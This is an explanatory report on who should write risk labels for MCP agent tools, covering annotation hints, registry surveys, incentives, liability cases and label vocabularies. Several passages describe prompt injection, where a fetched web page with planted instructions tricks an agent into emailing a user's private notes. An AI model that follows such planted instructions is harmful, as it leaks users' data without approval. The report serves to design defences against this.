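# Risk labels for agent tools set by hosts, administrators and third parties instead of server authors

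## What tool risk labels are for and who writes them now

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, query a database, book a flight or delete a file. One task may take dozens of calls, and few people want to approve every one, so there has to be a rule for which calls can run without approval. Any such rule depends on information about what the tools can do, and a *risk label* is any statement of that information, whoever makes it. The most basic label separates tools that only read data from tools that can destroy it.

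If a label marks a dangerous tool as harmless, the agent may delete or send something that nobody approved. Marking a harmless tool as dangerous does less harm, but the user then has to answer an unnecessary prompt every time the agent calls the tool.

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. In MCP, a *server* is a program that offers tools. A *host* is the application that runs the model, connects to servers and can ask the user before a call. In the specification, "client" often means the part of the host that exchanges messages with a server. Thousands of independent authors publish servers, and each writes the names and descriptions of their server's tools, and normally the risk labels too. This arrangement is *self-declaration*, in which the labeller (the party whose label the host acts on) is the person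 or company that wrote the tool.

### How a host finds and calls a tool

Take a small server that stores a user's notes and offers two tools, `list_notes` and `delete_note`. The host begins with a request named `tools/list`. The server replies with one entry per tool, and the entry for the second might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_note",
  "description": "Delete a note permanently",
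  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "note_id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["note_id"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

The input schema defines the arguments the tool accepts. The last block holds the *annotations*, fields in which a server describes how its own tool behaves. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification page that defines these messages, makes the whole block optional.

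The host passes the names, descriptions and schemas to the model. Suppose the user asks the agent to delete last year's shopping lists. The model selects `list_notes`, the host sends a `tools/call` request with that name, and the server runs its code and returns the notes. The model then picks out an old shopping list and selects `delete_note` with that note's identifier. The risk label is for use before the host sends this second call, when it can still stop and ask the user.

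The host's only information from the server about `delete_note` is what the author wrote in the tool's entry. The code may run on a machine the host cannot inspect, and the protocol does not ensure that the code matches the description or annotations. A tool named `list_notes` with a read-only annotation could delete every note on the server, and the messages before it ran would look the same as those for a tool that only lists notes.

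According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the current revision of the specification, dated 28 July 2026, removed the opening handshake between host and server, so each request now stands alone. It also added a field that specifies how long the host may reuse a tool list before fetching it again. A host may therefore base a decision on annotations it received some minutes earlier. *Key Changes* lists no change to the annotations themselves.

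### The four hints

Four annotations describe behaviour. All are true-or-false values, and each has a default that applies when the author leaves it out.

| Annotation | What "true" means | Default | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something, not just add to it | true | Warn the user before the call |
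| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | true | Distrust the output |

The second hint applies only when the first is false, since a tool that changes nothing has no changes to classify. The third covers whether a call can be safely repeated, which is easy to confuse with safety in general. `delete_note` is both destructive and idempotent. Deleting the same note twice leaves the same result as deleting it once, so if the connection drops and the host cannot tell whether the call went through, it can send the call again. The fourth concerns a tool's output as much as its actions. A fetched web page may contain text planted to mislead the model, and a host that knows the tool reaches outside can check its output more strictly. What counts as outside depends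 on the deployment. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 blog post by the Model Context Protocol maintainers, notes that "external" might mean beyond the company network or beyond the local machine.

Each default is the riskiest value. If the notes server's author writes no annotations, a host that follows the specification has to treat `list_notes` just as it treats `delete_note`, and the user gets a prompt for every call to `list_notes`.

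A host that honours the annotation defaults already assumes that a tool may be destructive, so an author who writes `destructiveHint: true` tells it nothing new. Only the values that differ from the defaults (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent, closed-world) can change the host's behaviour, and all four are reassurances that let it take fewer precautions. A host could safely accept a warning from an unknown author. The source of a label matters most when the label is a reassurance.

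### The rule about trust, and how it arose

The Model Context Protocol specification requires hosts to treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers (a MUST). Most of the related protections are recommendations (SHOULDs), which implementers can depart from. Under these, a human should always be able to deny a call, and the host should ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, show the user the inputs before sending them, and log tool use for later audit.

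Two other official texts are stricter. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the reference page for annotations in the project's C# library, advises clients never to make tool-use decisions based on annotations from untrusted servers. The principles that Model Context Protocol (2025) published with the previous revision require hosts to obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool. The maintainers evidently do not take this requirement literally, since their March post gives automatic approval of a read-only tool from a trusted server as an example of what annotations are good for. Under a literal reading, every call would wait for a person, and risk labels would make almost no difference.

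The rule's effect therefore depends on which servers count as trusted, and the specification leaves that to each host. According to the same post, most hosts trust all installed servers equally. If so, the rule excludes very few servers, because the user has installed, or at least connected, nearly every server the host can call.

The revision of 26 March 2025 added annotations to the standard as a way to express whether a tool is read-only or destructive, according to its change list (Model Context Protocol, 2025). During the review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if a host could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer, another participant, concluded that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even `title`, which only sets a display name.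 The specification takes a middle position. It calls every annotation a hint and tells hosts to distrust hints by default, but a host may rely on them as far as it trusts the server.

The compromise only partly answers Spahr-Summers. The host can use the hint if it already has reason to trust the author, but that reason has to come from outside the protocol, for instance because the same company runs both the server and the host. Even then, an honest author may have labelled carelessly. If the author is unknown, the person installing the server still has a label that should not decide anything, which is about where Hosmer would have left them.

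### How much labelling authors actually do

Two surveys from the summer of 2026 counted how often server authors write risk labels, and their headline figures appear to contradict each other.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) surveyed remote servers, which operators run on their own machines and hosts reach over the internet. The study sent `tools/list` to all 9,234 remote targets in a snapshot of the official MCP registry taken on 27 July 2026. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, and most of the others failed to connect. The replies described 98,291 tools, 74.0% of which had at least one of the four hints.

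One publisher raises that figure considerably. Its 1,274 servers supplied 44,227 tools, 45% of the total, and every one had all four hints filled in. Without this publisher, the share drops to 52.8%, which leaves 47.2% of the remaining tools with no hints. The most common combination of values in the full survey (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent, open-world) is the same publisher's template. It appears on 39.9% of all tools but on only 7.3% of other publishers' tools. A value from a template may well be correct, but it is poor evidence that anyone considered the particular tool, and Trofimov and Novikov decline to treat the values as signs of what server authors intended.

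In their data, `destructiveHint`, the one field they regard as being about risk, appears on 65.8% of tools, but mostly alongside a read-only mark, where it has no meaning. Only 12.9% of tools carry a destructive or non-destructive classification that applies (11.7% without the dominant publisher). Some of the other 87% still have a usable label, because an author who marks a tool read-only has already answered the more basic question of whether it changes anything. Without the dominant publisher, another 26.0% of tools pair the hint with a read-only mark, so about 38% have an explicit declaration on the point. An unknown number of others carry `readOnlyHint: true` and nothing about destruction.

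Only 3.1% of all tools are explicitly labeled destructive, but this figure doesn't measure how many tools can destroy data. Omitting the field already means "potentially destructive", so a server author loses nothing by leaving it out of a tool such as `delete_note`.

The second survey looked at local servers, which a user installs as a package and the host starts on the user's machine. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from 7,258 in the registry distributed through npm, the main package collection for JavaScript. Afsar tried to start each server once, without making repairs or supplying passwords or keys, and 195 ran. Those 195 offered 2,766 tools, 58.8% of which had no annotations.

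The dominant publisher accounts for about two thirds of the nearly 33-point gap between 74.0% and 41.2%, which leaves 52.8% against 41.2%. The two surveys also cover almost separate populations, since only about one registered server in twenty declares both a package and a remote address. Remote server authors may really annotate more often, but neither paper tests why they would, and the smaller survey is weak evidence on the point. Each of Afsar's 194 servers with tools had annotations on either all of its tools (72 servers) or none (122 servers), so the percentage reflects 194 decisions rather than a separate decision for each of the 2,766 tools. The largest server alone had 300 tools, more than a tenth of the total. If its author had decided the other way, the result would have shifted by about as much as the remaining gap.

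The all-or-nothing pattern suggests that server authors decide whether to annotate once per server rather than tool by tool. The remote servers Trofimov and Novikov studied loosely fit this pattern. Among those with several tools and at least one hint, 76.7% used more than one combination of values, but on the median server a single combination covered 79.4% of the tools.

The evidence conflicts on whether popular servers annotate more of their tools, so popularity is so far no reason to expect labels. Afsar ran the same test on a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers and found that 41.5% of their tools lacked annotations, against 58.8% in the random draw, but only 16 servers in that set ran. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, took 100 servers from the top of GitHub's popularity ranking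 and found annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools, which leaves 82.5% without them. Timing may explain some of the difference. Shi and colleagues gathered their vulnerability records in February 2026, and if the tool lists date from the same period, annotations had existed for less than a year.

The free-text description does not often make up for a missing annotation either. In the same study, 65.2% of tool descriptions stated only the basic function, and 7.0% mentioned security restrictions or misuse.

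All these figures measure whether a label is present, and none of the three studies measured how many labels are true. Trofimov and Novikov called no tools, Afsar called none with side effects, and Shi and colleagues counted which fields server authors had filled in.

### Proposals for more annotations

The four hints also omit information that a careful host would want. `list_notes` is read-only, and an honest author marks it that way. But suppose the notes hold private data, a second tool fetches a web page containing planted instructions, and a third can send email. An attacker who controls the page may be able to trick the model into emailing the notes to a stranger. The programmer and writer Simon Willison named this combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". No annotation on `list_notes` records that it reads private data, and `openWorldHint`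 on the other two tools only partly conveys that one brings in untrusted content and the other can send data out.

In March 2026 the maintainers counted five open Specification Enhancement Proposals, the project's formal documents for proposing additions. Staff at GitHub and OpenAI had drafted one on trust and sensitivity after running into gaps in their own use of MCP. A second proposed a broad set of annotations for governance and user interfaces. The other three, at an earlier stage, would each add a single field: `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` or `trustedHint`. In April an interest group formed to consider such ideas together, though it can only make recommendations. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists four drafts on the group's agenda: the first two above, one for a check before a call, and one for model preferences.

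None of these proposals has become part of the standard. The July revision added no tool annotations, and the Model Context Protocol index of accepted and final proposals, with entries up to 5 October 2026, contains none of them. The roadmap from Model Context Protocol (2026), updated on 16 November, sets the next release for 30 March 2027 and closes the review window in mid-January. Each older proposal needs a sponsor and a place in the queue before its next formal review. The only annotation work among the listed priorities concerns a different feature, which marks the intended audience and priority of a piece of content, and the maintainers are considering whether to retire it. Under the project's rules, a proposal that goes 180 days without a sponsor becomes dormant and its file is closed, though a new sponsor can revive it.

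The roadmap is not binding, and work outside its priorities can still be accepted. But anyone building a host in the winter of 2026–27 can expect to have the same four hints until at least the end of March, and probably longer.

Authors who want to declare more can already put their own labels in `_meta`, a general-purpose field in every tool definition. An ordinary host will not recognise these labels, so this works mainly where one organisation controls both the server and the host.

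### Who else could write the label

New annotations would let authors describe their tools more fully, but authors would still write the labels, and the rule about untrusted servers would apply to the new fields too. Alternatively, someone else could write the labels. The host's maker could write them and ship them with the application. An organisation's administrator could label the tools that employees use and enforce those labels through settings or a gateway, a program between the host and servers that can filter tools and block calls. Or the host could look up the tool in a shared label database that a community, company or public body maintains for many servers.

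Hosts, administrators and third parties don't have the server author's motive to make a tool look harmless. But they didn't write the tools, so they have to find out what each one does, for thousands of tools whose code may change without notice. The question is when their labels are a better basis than the author's for letting a tool run unattended, given that some tools will have no label, some labels will be out of date, and all labels take work to produce.

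## Choosing the labeller: incentives and accountability

Having someone other than the server's author label a tool removes one motive for error but introduces others. Any labeller may gain by labelling a dangerous tool harmless (a *falsely safe* label) or a harmless tool dangerous (a *falsely cautious* label). How much it gains from each depends largely on who pays it and who can retaliate when a label turns out to be wrong.

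| Labeller | Knows best | Gain from a falsely safe label | Gain from a falsely cautious label | Who bears the harm | Who can punish the labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server author | The code and coming changes to it | Fewer prompts, so more use | Little, beyond cover after an accident | Users | Registries and hosts, by dropping the server; customers, by leaving |
| Host maker | The application and how people use it | Fewer interruptions, more usable tools | Less blame for accidents; an edge for its own tools | Users; authors of mislabelled tools | Customers, by leaving; authors, by suing |
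| Administrator | The organisation's data, accounts and rules | Fewer complaints from colleagues | Less blame for accidents | The organisation itself | The employer |
| Database operator | Whatever its checks reveal | Fees, if authors pay; wider coverage | A name for vigilance | Users; authors of mislabelled tools | Subscribers, by cancelling; authors, by suing |

Host makers share much of server authors' interest in fewer prompts. The Model Context Protocol maintainers wrote in their March post that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction, and a host that interrupts less is easier to sell to them. Many host makers also publish servers. The interest group on annotations includes people from Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic, which the maintainers describe as building both hosts and servers. Such a company has a commercial reason to label competitors'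 servers strictly and its own leniently.

The administrator is the only outside labeller whose own organisation suffers from both kinds of error. It can lose data when a label understates the risk and working time when a label overstates it. Administrators also know things that no server author can, such as whether the account behind `delete_note` holds test data or the company's only copy. But they are likely to err on the side of caution, because they may lose their jobs over an accident but probably not over a few unnecessary prompts a day for each of 500 colleagues.

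### The case for the server's author

Self-declaration has advantages. The author knows that `list_notes` also updates a "last opened" date on every note, which an outsider would learn only by reading the code or watching the tool run. An author who changes a tool can update its label in the same release. Self-declaration also divides the work among people who already understand their own tools, whereas a central labeller would have to study all 98,291 tools that Trofimov and Novikov counted on remote servers.

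Some server authors also have a reputation to lose. Suppose a file-storage company publishes a server for its own service. Its customers already trust it with their files, so it could do them far more damage directly than through a misleading annotation, and a customer who caught it lying could cancel the contract. An outsider's label may add little here.

The argument is stronger still inside one organisation, where the people who write the tool and the people harmed by a bad label have the same employer. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose requiring servers to declare each tool's capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and how far its output can be trusted. They think hosts can probably believe these declarations for in-house tools. In an open market, they think a company would need further safeguards, such as restricting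 agents to trusted vendors or requiring someone to certify a tool's labels before the company connects it.

Reputation works only if somebody notices the false label and connects the damage to it. If notes disappear during a task of forty tool calls, the user may well blame the model. An unknown author who gets caught can publish the same package under another name. An author's knowledge of the code doesn't help either if the author never uses it to set the label. The two registry surveys found all-or-nothing labelling and template values, which suggest that some authors don't. An honest author may also not know how the customer will deploy the tool.

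A server author's own risk labels are most reliable when the author is an identifiable vendor whose customers would notice a dishonest label and could leave. A host often already has grounds to trust such a vendor. Outside labels are most useful for the remaining servers, provided the outsider is more reliable than an unknown author, which depends partly on who pays the outsider.

### What happened when websites paid for a seal

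An obvious way for a label database to cover its costs is to charge server authors for a "verified" mark. Websites bought similar marks two decades ago. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, let a site display its seal if the site accepted TRUSTe's privacy rules and paid up to $7,999 a year.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether TRUSTe's seal went to better sites. The study compared TRUSTe's membership list with safety ratings for about half a million of the web's most visited sites. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. It gave each sign-up form a fresh email address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each site's downloadable programs on a virtual computer, which it then scanned for spyware.

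Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) failed these tests, compared with 2.5% of the 528,457 sites without one. In this sample, the seal was more common among untrustworthy sites (0.38%) than trustworthy ones (0.17%), so a visitor with no other information should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing it.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. Sites that visitors would otherwise avoid have the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out because it relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. It received a fee only for the sites it certified. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. Between January 2003 and the study, it received 3,416 complaints about members and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

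The membership also seems to have worsened over time. None of the 28 members in January 1998 counted as untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. The comparison applies later ratings to earlier years, so it shows which sites joined and stayed, but not whether any site changed its behaviour.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when an early version appeared, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both accounts could be true because they concern different standards. TRUSTe checked privacy practices, and its rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or prohibit advertising software in its downloads. Edelman, who disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argued that visitors took the seal as a sign of general good conduct. Another possible objection is that sites with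 seals tend to be complex and so have more ways to fail an automated test. When Edelman restricted the comparison to sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the association weakened but did not disappear.

Edelman's comparison group suggests that a label may still be reliable when the labelled party pays for it. BBBOnLine, a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year, yet only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample (1.0%) failed. The two organisations had much the same source of income but vetted applicants differently. BBBOnLine required membership of a local bureau, a satisfactory record of handling complaints and compliance with about three dozen rules. The evidence in its favour is weak, because with so few sites the difference from the average was not statistically significant, and among the more complex sites the estimate had the opposite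 sign.

BBBOnLine's careful vetting also limited its reach. The programme reported 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and closed to new ones before Edelman's paper appeared. A label database operator who inspects every tool thoroughly should expect the same difficulty.

The TRUSTe result applies most directly to a database in which authors apply and pay for a favourable label. It applies much less when the operator labels every tool in a registry, because authors then cannot choose whether to be labelled. Tool labels can also be more precise than a seal, since "read-only" is a specific claim that somebody can test, while visitors had to guess what TRUSTe's mark covered.

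### What happened when someone else paid the auditor

Edelman observed an existing market, so could not show the effect of changing who pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed who pays in a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat.

Gujarat requires heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit, and each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost around 40,000. Presumably, then, many auditors were not taking all the measurements they reported.

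The sample was all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 233 of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned the auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900).
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
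- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the other plants without telling the auditors. Under the ordinary system, 29% of readings falsely put the plant below the legal limit, many of them just below it. The new rules cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two, so the same firms evidently reported more honestly when the arrangement rewarded it. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

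This is strong evidence that an outside inspector's honesty depends on the terms of the job, but it does not isolate the effect of payment, because the four changes were made together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. Without repeat readings, a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still attract business. A label database funded by hosts instead of server authors has therefore adopted only part of what worked in Gujarat. It would also need a second reviewer to relabel a random sample of tools, and some consequence for a first reviewer whose labels were often wrong.

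Two features of the Gujarat system have no counterpart for MCP tools. An engineer can settle a dispute about a pollution reading by measuring again with standard equipment, but two competent reviewers may disagree about whether overwriting a note counts as destroying it. The regulator could also close a plant or have its electricity cut off, and nobody has comparable power over MCP server authors. Volunteers who maintain a free database have no client pressing them for a lenient label, so their errors are more likely to come from neglect than from corruption.

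Stacklok, a commercial outside labeller, sells organisations a curated registry of MCP servers and a gateway. The customers who pay it want accurate labels, though they also want plenty of approved servers. Stacklok (2026) proposes that the registry act as a "trust broker" by comparing each server's annotations with its source code. Craig McLuckie, its chief executive, calls the comparison a "natural next step" in the main text of the post but describes it as already done in the questions and answers below. A prospective customer would want to know whether the comparison is already being done, and how often a second reviewer agrees with the first.

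### When a warning leads to a lawsuit

The websites and factories in these studies wanted favourable reports, and the studies measured how often they got ones they didn't deserve. Neither study covers the opposite error, a label that is too cautious. Such a label can drive away a server author's customers, and the author may sue. The longest-running test of that risk comes from security software.

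Malwarebytes and Enigma Software both sell programs that find and remove malicious software. On 5 October 2016 Malwarebytes changed its criteria, and its software began flagging two Enigma products as "threats" and "potentially unwanted programs" and disabling them on customers' computers. It later blocked Enigma's websites as "malicious". Enigma sued within two days of the change in criteria, and later alleged that Malwarebytes was retaliating for Enigma's separate lawsuit against a Malwarebytes affiliate.

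Malwarebytes first relied on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law that protects companies from many suits over material they filter or block. A trial judge dismissed the case on that ground in 2017. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived it, holding that section 230 does not protect blocking driven by "anticompetitive animus".

Malwarebytes next argued that its labels were opinions, which cannot be false advertising. The trial judge agreed, and Enigma appealed. In *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held by two votes to one that "malicious" and "threat" are claims of fact when a security company applies them to a program, because evidence can show whether the program is malware. The court found "potentially unwanted program" too vague to be a factual claim. Judge Patrick Bumatay, dissenting, considered all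 three terms opinions and warned that the ruling would have a chilling effect on security companies.

Back in the trial court, Malwarebytes argued that a label inside a product is not an advertisement. The judge, who had dismissed the case twice before, let it proceed in June 2024. That ruling, the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Renewed Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint*, is apparently the latest in the case. According to Enigma, the warnings appeared during a free trial, beside a button inviting the user to upgrade. The judge distinguished this from earlier cases about companies that publish information on an industry in which they do not compete. In one of those, a court found that a database classifying pharmaceutical products for insurers was not commercial speech. The rulings in Enigma's case all took its allegations as true, as courts must at that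 stage, and none decided whether the labels were false.

For tool labels, a host maker that also sells servers and marks a competitor's tool as dangerous is in the position most like that of Malwarebytes. An independent database operator is less exposed to false-advertising claims, but a labelled company can sue on other grounds. Sky/Tek, a pair of technology companies, says it sued the security company Infoblox in November 2025 for defamation, a claim that does not require the two sides to be competitors. Administrators face the least legal risk because their labels normally stay inside the organisation.

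Governments can also put pressure on a labeller. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of websites, sued the US Federal Trade Commission in February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *NewsGuard Sues FTC Over Probe Into Alleged Advertising Boycotts*, 2026). NewsGuard contends that the agency's investigation is retaliation for its ratings.

### How the risk of a suit shapes labels

In *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, law professor Eric Goldman predicts that most security vendors will never again classify another security vendor's product as a threat, even when it deserves the label. His prediction concerns direct competitors and is not backed by a count of labels withdrawn or withheld. But the risk of litigation does give vendors a reason to stay silent. Malwarebytes was still defending a lawsuit over its labels nearly eight years after it applied them, which it would have avoided by not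 applying them.

A second response is to use vaguer labels. The only term that the appeals court ruled Enigma could not sue over was the vaguest, so a cautious lawyer might prefer "review recommended" to "deletes data". That label would be hard to sue over, but almost useless to a host deciding whether to ask the user. Precise labels also have legal advantages. Enigma still has to prove that the labels were false, and the developer of `delete_note` could hardly prove that "can delete notes" is false. The court's reading of "malicious" also depended on the intent behind a program. A label that describes what a tool can do, and cites the line of code or the test that demonstrates it, makes no claim about anyone's intentions and gives the labeller evidence to bring to court.

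Because MCP's defaults are cautious, a missing warning does less damage than it does in antivirus software, where an unflagged program simply runs. A database operator could therefore list only the tools it has found to be read-only. No server author could then complain of a false warning, although one might still object to being left out. This approach depends on hosts applying the defaults, and the maintainers say that hosts vary in how strictly they do so. Every error the operator published would also be a tool wrongly labelled as safe, which would harm users.

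### Who answers when a host acts on someone else's label

Suppose a label database lists a tool as read-only, so the host skips the confirmation prompt, and the tool deletes a user's notes. The server author wrote the tool, the database operator labelled it read-only, and the host's maker decided to rely on the database. The user probably has an agreement with the host's maker and none with the operator, so the user will complain to the host's maker first.

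A host maker may find it difficult to pass complaints about labels on to the labeller. TRUSTe's terms, as Edelman reported, prohibited users from relying on its certifications, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings. Free software usually comes with similar terms. Stacklok's ToolHive, for example, uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which offers the software without warranty and excludes most claims for damages. A host maker that builds on a free database under such terms should assume that it bears all the risk. One that pays for labels can try to negotiate a maximum error rate, a deadline for corrections or compensation.

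Edelman proposed making certifiers liable for negligence, but noted that similar suits against credit-rating agencies and auditors had produced mixed results. Such a rule would balance the pressure from suits like Enigma's, which punish only false warnings.

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive matters more for hosts than for label databases. It applies, through the national laws that implement it, to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and includes compensation for the destruction of data that people do not use professionally. A consumer whose notes were destroyed could therefore have a claim against the maker of a defective host application, even if a third party wrote the label. Under the directive's preamble, information is not itself a product, so a bare list of labels probably falls outside the directive, as does free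 and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Business losses remain mostly a matter of contract. No court has yet applied these rules to a tool label.

A current American case shows how a disputed label can spread before anyone settles who is responsible for it. In December 2025 the security company Koi Security published a report linking websites of MeetingTV, a video-meeting company, to a Chinese hacking operation. MeetingTV asked Koi to correct the report and to contact the other security vendors that had labelled its sites malicious, then sued in March, according to Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings* (2026). MeetingTV alleges that Koi's AI system invented the program on which Koi based the link. Expert Insights' *Palo Alto-Owned KOI Security Accused Of Publishing AI Hallucinated Findings* calls the allegation contested,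 and lists Verizon, Avast and Cloudflare among the companies that MeetingTV says blocked its sites as a result of the report.

Koi later updated the report to say that a review had found no evidence connecting MeetingTV's domain to Chinese malicious activity, according to the Israeli news site CTech. Palo Alto Networks, Koi's new owner, has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that researchers need protection from defamation claims over good-faith errors. OODA Loop's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI error* lists Koi, its four founders and Palo Alto Networks as defendants, but not the companies that allegedly acted on the report.

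MeetingTV thus went after the source of the label, although the blocking it complains of happened at companies that relied on that source. Correcting the original report did not by itself unblock anything. A host that copies labels from a database is in the same position as those companies, and it can withdraw a bad label promptly only if it has recorded where each label came from.

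## What a label must record, and which label wins when several disagree

For each label, a host needs to record who set it, what its words mean, exactly which tool it describes and how the labeller assessed that tool. These details rarely cause trouble while the server's author is the only labeller. Once the host also takes labels from a database and an administrator, some will conflict, and the host needs a rule for choosing between them.

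### Which words to use

"Destructive" has no agreed meaning. Under MCP's hint, an honest author could mark `send_email` non-destructive because sending a message adds something and deletes nothing. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any tool that could permanently erase or replace data, contact people, transfer funds or run any command it is given. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) also has a single class for deleting data, reaching people and moving money. A database that used either paper's definition would mark `send_email` destructive and contradict its author, though each label would be correct under its own definition.

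Labellers also disagree when they share a definition. Yao and colleagues gave two language models the same guide and 366 tools, and their labels for whether a tool was destructive matched 89% of the time. Two people then checked a sample of the final labels. They disagreed with the models' labels on 5 of the 56 tools they felt sure about. In all five, the models had labelled an action as destructive when the people considered it reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project.

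Disputes of that kind are about whether someone can undo the action, and a vocabulary can address this directly. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes, from R0 for calls that only read to R4 for the worst cases. R1 requires that the user can restore the earlier state exactly, while R2 allows a limited difference that the user accepts. Sending content to outsiders is always R4, because deleting a message does not remove what its readers learned from it. Waghmare and Sufi compared their draft labels for 481 tools with classes derived from the tools' MCP hints, and 118 differed. In 61 of those cases, the difference changed whether the host would ask for approval. The classes derived from hints were more lenient for 20 of these tools and stricter for 41. Nobody has established which set is more accurate.

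A label for reversibility does not cover the theft of data through read-only tools such as `list_notes`. To cover that risk, a labeller can record whether a tool reads private data, takes in untrusted content or can send data out, the three capabilities in Willison's "lethal trifecta". The Model Context Protocol maintainers quote a reader of Willison's newsletter who proposed a field for each capability, so that a host could refuse to combine all three.

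People who are not programmers may find labels easier to understand if they describe everyday consequences. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) used four: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. In an experiment with 113 participants, one group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each consequence. They chose "ask", which left the decision for later, for 114 of their 140 rules. Their rate of blocking actions that went beyond the agent's task was about 20 percentage points lower than that of participants who approved every action individually.

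A labeller can combine these vocabularies. The maintainers suggest asking what a client would do differently because of a proposed annotation, and outside labels can pass the same test. A reasonable label would record a tool's effect on data (reads, changes or destroys), which of the three capabilities behind data theft it has, and whether it spends money. Using a single scale for effects avoids the overlap between `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint`. The host can turn the label into everyday language when it asks the user.

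### Server, tool or single call

Using one label for a whole server takes the least work, but it would give `list_notes` the same warning as `delete_note`. A server-wide label suits facts that hold for every tool on the server, such as who operates it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) labels individual tools, which works well when a tool does one thing but badly for general-purpose tools. Its specification uses the example of `execute_sql`, which accepts any database query as text. One query might count the rows in a table and the next might delete the table. The *manage_files* entry in the vendor PolicyLayer's label database rates a file tool "critical" because it can delete files, although the tool also lists and moves them.

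*SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), a draft proposal for MCP, describes the unnecessary prompts that result when such a tool has to declare its worst behaviour. Under the proposal, the host would send the intended arguments in a `tools/resolve` request before the call, and the server would return annotations for that operation. This would make an honest author's labels more precise, but the server would still supply them, so the rule about untrusted servers applies too.

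An outside labeller can write rules about arguments instead. Waghmare and Sufi give each tool a class based on its broadest effect, then add rules that lower the class for specific arguments. For example, a rule for `manage_files` might treat calls with the action "list" as read-only. If no rule matches, the original class stands. SQL is harder, because a query that begins with SELECT can call a function that changes data. Waghmare and Sufi therefore recommend that each rule describe a narrow form known to be safe, and that labellers not assume a call is safe just because it contains no dangerous keyword. Mistakes are still easy to make, and their own AI-assisted review proposed a read-only rating for a tool named `browser_find` and missed an option that sets an output filename.

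Sometimes even the arguments do not contain enough information. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the severity of agents' actions. The arguments of `send_email` show whether the recipient is an outsider, but grading the rescheduling of a calendar event requires looking up the event to see who is invited. Ntousakis (2026), in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, found a similar problem with a GitHub tool that reads files from both public and private code repositories. He suggests either having the tool report the confidentiality of what it returns or splitting it into `get_public_file` and `get_private_file`. Both remedies normally need the server author's cooperation.

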